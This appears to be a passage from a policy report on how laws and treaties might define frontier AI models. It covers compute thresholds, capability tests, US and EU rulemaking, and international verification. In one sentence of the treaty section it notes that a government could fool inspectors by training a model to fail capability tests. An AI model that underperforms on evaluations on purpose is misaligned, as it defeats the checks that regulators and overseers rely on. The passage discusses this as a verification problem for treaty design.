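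Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline. If Congress does neither, even an agency with clear instructions may not finish a rule. Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules under Executive Order 14110 in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and hadn't completed them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

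A company can then challenge the new definition in court. *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as they find it persuasive.

Suppose Congress had copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose also that in 2028 an agency announced that 10^25 operations were now enough to reach that performance. If the statute didn't explicitly let the agency publish such figures, a developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations could sue, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's interpretation. *Legal Considerations* adds that even an explicit power to update compute figures might not allow the agency to switch to another measure.

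Congress could avoid that problem by giving the agency a broader power, but judges might then apply the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency can't decide a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorised it to. In an example from *Legal Considerations*, an agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of AI reaches leading capabilities with little compute. The agency adds a capability test, but a court sceptical of regulation holds that Congress never clearly approved such a large extension.

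The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking Congress can delegate, but this limit is currently weak. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, and in 2025 it declined to make the test stricter. A carefully written statute could therefore still give an agency flexibility in defining a term. It would name the term, state which risks the definition should address, and expressly allow the agency to use compute, benchmarks or other tests of capability.

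### A federal definition based on capabilities

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, develop a capability-based definition. Congress would direct CAISI to consult the private sector and create a process for updating the definition regularly. The proposal is partly a response to the risk that existing legal definitions will diverge further.

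An explicit instruction from Congress would remove most of the doubt that *Loper Bright* created. California could also adopt a federal definition without conflict, because SB 53 requires its Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal definitions where this fits the law's purposes. The main weakness is that developers would help shape the test that determines their duties. They know the most about their models, but a leading company might prefer a test that also covered its smaller competitors. CAISI would need to publish its reasons and hear from people outside the industry.

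The White House has been developing a definition for a different purpose, a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework was nearly final, but that it was still unclear what counts as a frontier model, how the review process would work, and whether the framework would be truly voluntary.

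The answer to the last of these questions determines how precise the definition has to be. Officials can invite the few developers whose models interest them if companies can refuse without consequences. But if a company could lose government contracts by refusing, every developer would need to know before training whether the framework covered its next model.

### A model that changes status during training

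Frequent updates keep a definition accurate but make it harder for companies to plan. Suppose a developer begins a nine-month training run in January and expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU threshold, so the developer does not budget for systemic-risk duties. In March, the Commission adopts a delegated act lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24, because better training methods have made smaller models dangerous. The act could take effect in June, or in September if the Parliament or the Council asks for more time.

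The developer may therefore spend half a year not knowing its model's status. If the act passes, the developer has to notify the Commission, test for systemic risks and protect the model from theft. It can hire evaluators late, but it can't redo the training on more secure computers. Stopping training at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP would avoid the presumption but might leave the developer with an unfinished product.

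Raising the threshold is easier to manage. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, a developer at 3 × 10^25 would have wasted money on compliance, but it would have no new duties to prepare for. The Commission could therefore let increases take effect at once and give notice before decreases. For instance, a lower threshold might apply only to training runs that start at least six months after the Commission publishes it. Developers could rush to start training before the deadline, so the notice period shouldn't be much longer than companies need to prepare.

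Transitional rules can also protect models that already exist, and the AI Act offers several precedents:

- Providers of general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.
- Companies whose systems generated synthetic content before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet a labelling duty.
- Most high-risk systems already in use when their rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

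A two-year delay is too long for a leading model, which may be obsolete by then and so would in effect be exempt. A permanent exemption would be worse if the Commission had lowered the threshold because of a danger that the exempted models also pose. The four-month delay is the most useful precedent. A provider could notify the Commission and report serious incidents immediately, then use the four months to run longer tests and improve security. If the delay would be unsafe for a particular model, the Commission could designate that model individually.

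Banking regulators already combine annual updates with advance notice. Each November the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The board scores banks on agreed indicators such as size and links to other banks. A bank that moves into a higher category normally has until the January after next, about 14 months, to build up the extra capital that category requires. An AI regulator could copy the fixed annual date but would need a much shorter delay.

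### What countries could share

The EU is again seeking a global agreement on AI. Uuk, summarising a *Financial Times* report, writes that Commissioner Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, whose name recalls the Financial Stability Board. Such a board could publish common measurements and let each country decide what duties follow from them.

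Countries would find it easiest to start with shared terms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies from most countries, including China and the United States, published a standard vocabulary for AI in 2022. It describes general AI as handling a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance. A shared vocabulary helps officials understand one another, but "satisfactory" raises the same problem as "competently" in the AI Act.

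ISO standards typically take about three years to develop and need approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, so they suit vocabulary and general procedures better than thresholds. European standards bodies have also been slow. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems and had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The Commission hadn't yet asked them for standards on general-purpose models.

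The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, describe AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and social interaction. Each scale has five levels, the highest representing full human ability. Experts placed the leading language models of late 2024 at level 3 for language. Governments could use the scales as a common way to describe progress, but they couldn't yet use them to classify individual models, because the ratings are based on expert judgement about the state of the art and come with no fixed test or pass mark.

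Protocols are a better candidate for shared legal tests. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the international network of AI safety institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) in a joint trial on Llama 3.1 405B. Such trials can reveal whether two laboratories get different scores because of their settings. If countries agree on a fixed protocol, one regulator can use another's results without repeating every test.

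Sharing test questions is riskier. A government might pass them to a leading AI company in its own country, and questions about pathogens or cyberattacks could help an attacker. Each country could instead keep its own secret set, built to a shared specification, and publish only the results. The countries would first have to test several models on all the sets to check that the sets were equally difficult.

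Thresholds are the hardest to share because they reflect how much risk a country will accept and how much cost it will impose on its companies. Countries with different thresholds can still benefit from common measurements. Police in many countries measure drivers' blood alcohol in comparable units, but the usual limit is 0.08% in England and 0.05% in France. Similarly, a common way to count training compute would let a company do the calculation once and compare the result with both the European and American thresholds.

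The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could help governments agree on the evidence. Its 40 members summarise research every year, but their mandate excludes military uses and they can't prescribe policy. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, so the panel's findings may have less influence in the country with the most advanced models.

### China's interests

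China belongs to ISO and signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but it isn't a member of the network of institutes. Its government wants the UN to be the main forum for global AI rules and objects to small groups of countries setting them. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

Since August 2023, China's main rules on generative AI have required companies that offer such services to the Chinese public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The rules don't use a compute threshold, so a small model with a large audience may need more scrutiny than a powerful model that a company keeps in its laboratory, whereas Western frontier laws would usually require more scrutiny of the powerful model.

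In a treaty, China might accept a compute threshold more readily than a capability test. American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips, so its developers have learned to train strong models with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell below every general threshold now in force. For the same reason, the United States might prefer a test that covers efficient Chinese models. China would probably resist declaring how many advanced chips it has, since this would reveal how well the export controls were working.

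### What a treaty would need

A national regulator can demand a company's records and punish it for lying. Parties to a treaty have no such authority over one another, so they need evidence that another government can't easily fake.

Large training runs are hard to hide. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at about 4 × 10^14 operations per second on each H100 chip. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Foreign governments could probably find such a site from satellite images and its power supply. A run of 10^25 operations would take the same time on 10,000 chips, which could fit in an ordinary data centre. A lower threshold would therefore cover more models but give inspectors many more places to watch, and newer chips make monitoring harder.

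Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, because many chips can be used either to train models or to answer users' questions. Inspectors would need the operator's logs and a way to detect false ones. They could choose a few training steps at random, rerun them and check whether the model's parameters changed as recorded. But they would need access to the parameters and training data, which companies and governments are least willing to reveal.

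Capability tests are easier to cheat on because a government hiding a powerful model could show inspectors a weaker one or train the real one to fail.

The parties would also need a way to change the threshold. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes to the lists of chemicals can pass automatically if no country objects within 90 days, but one objection sends the proposal to the full conference. The parties first changed the lists in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect and a year after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in England. By comparison, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls eightfold in two years at the pace Epoch AI estimated.

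The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure. If its parties fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on substances the treaty already covers. The change binds every party about six months later, including those that voted against it. Adding a new substance takes a formal amendment that countries have to ratify. An AI treaty could similarly allow votes on the compute figure but require ratification for a new kind of test. China and the United States would then have to accept that other countries could outvote them on the figure.
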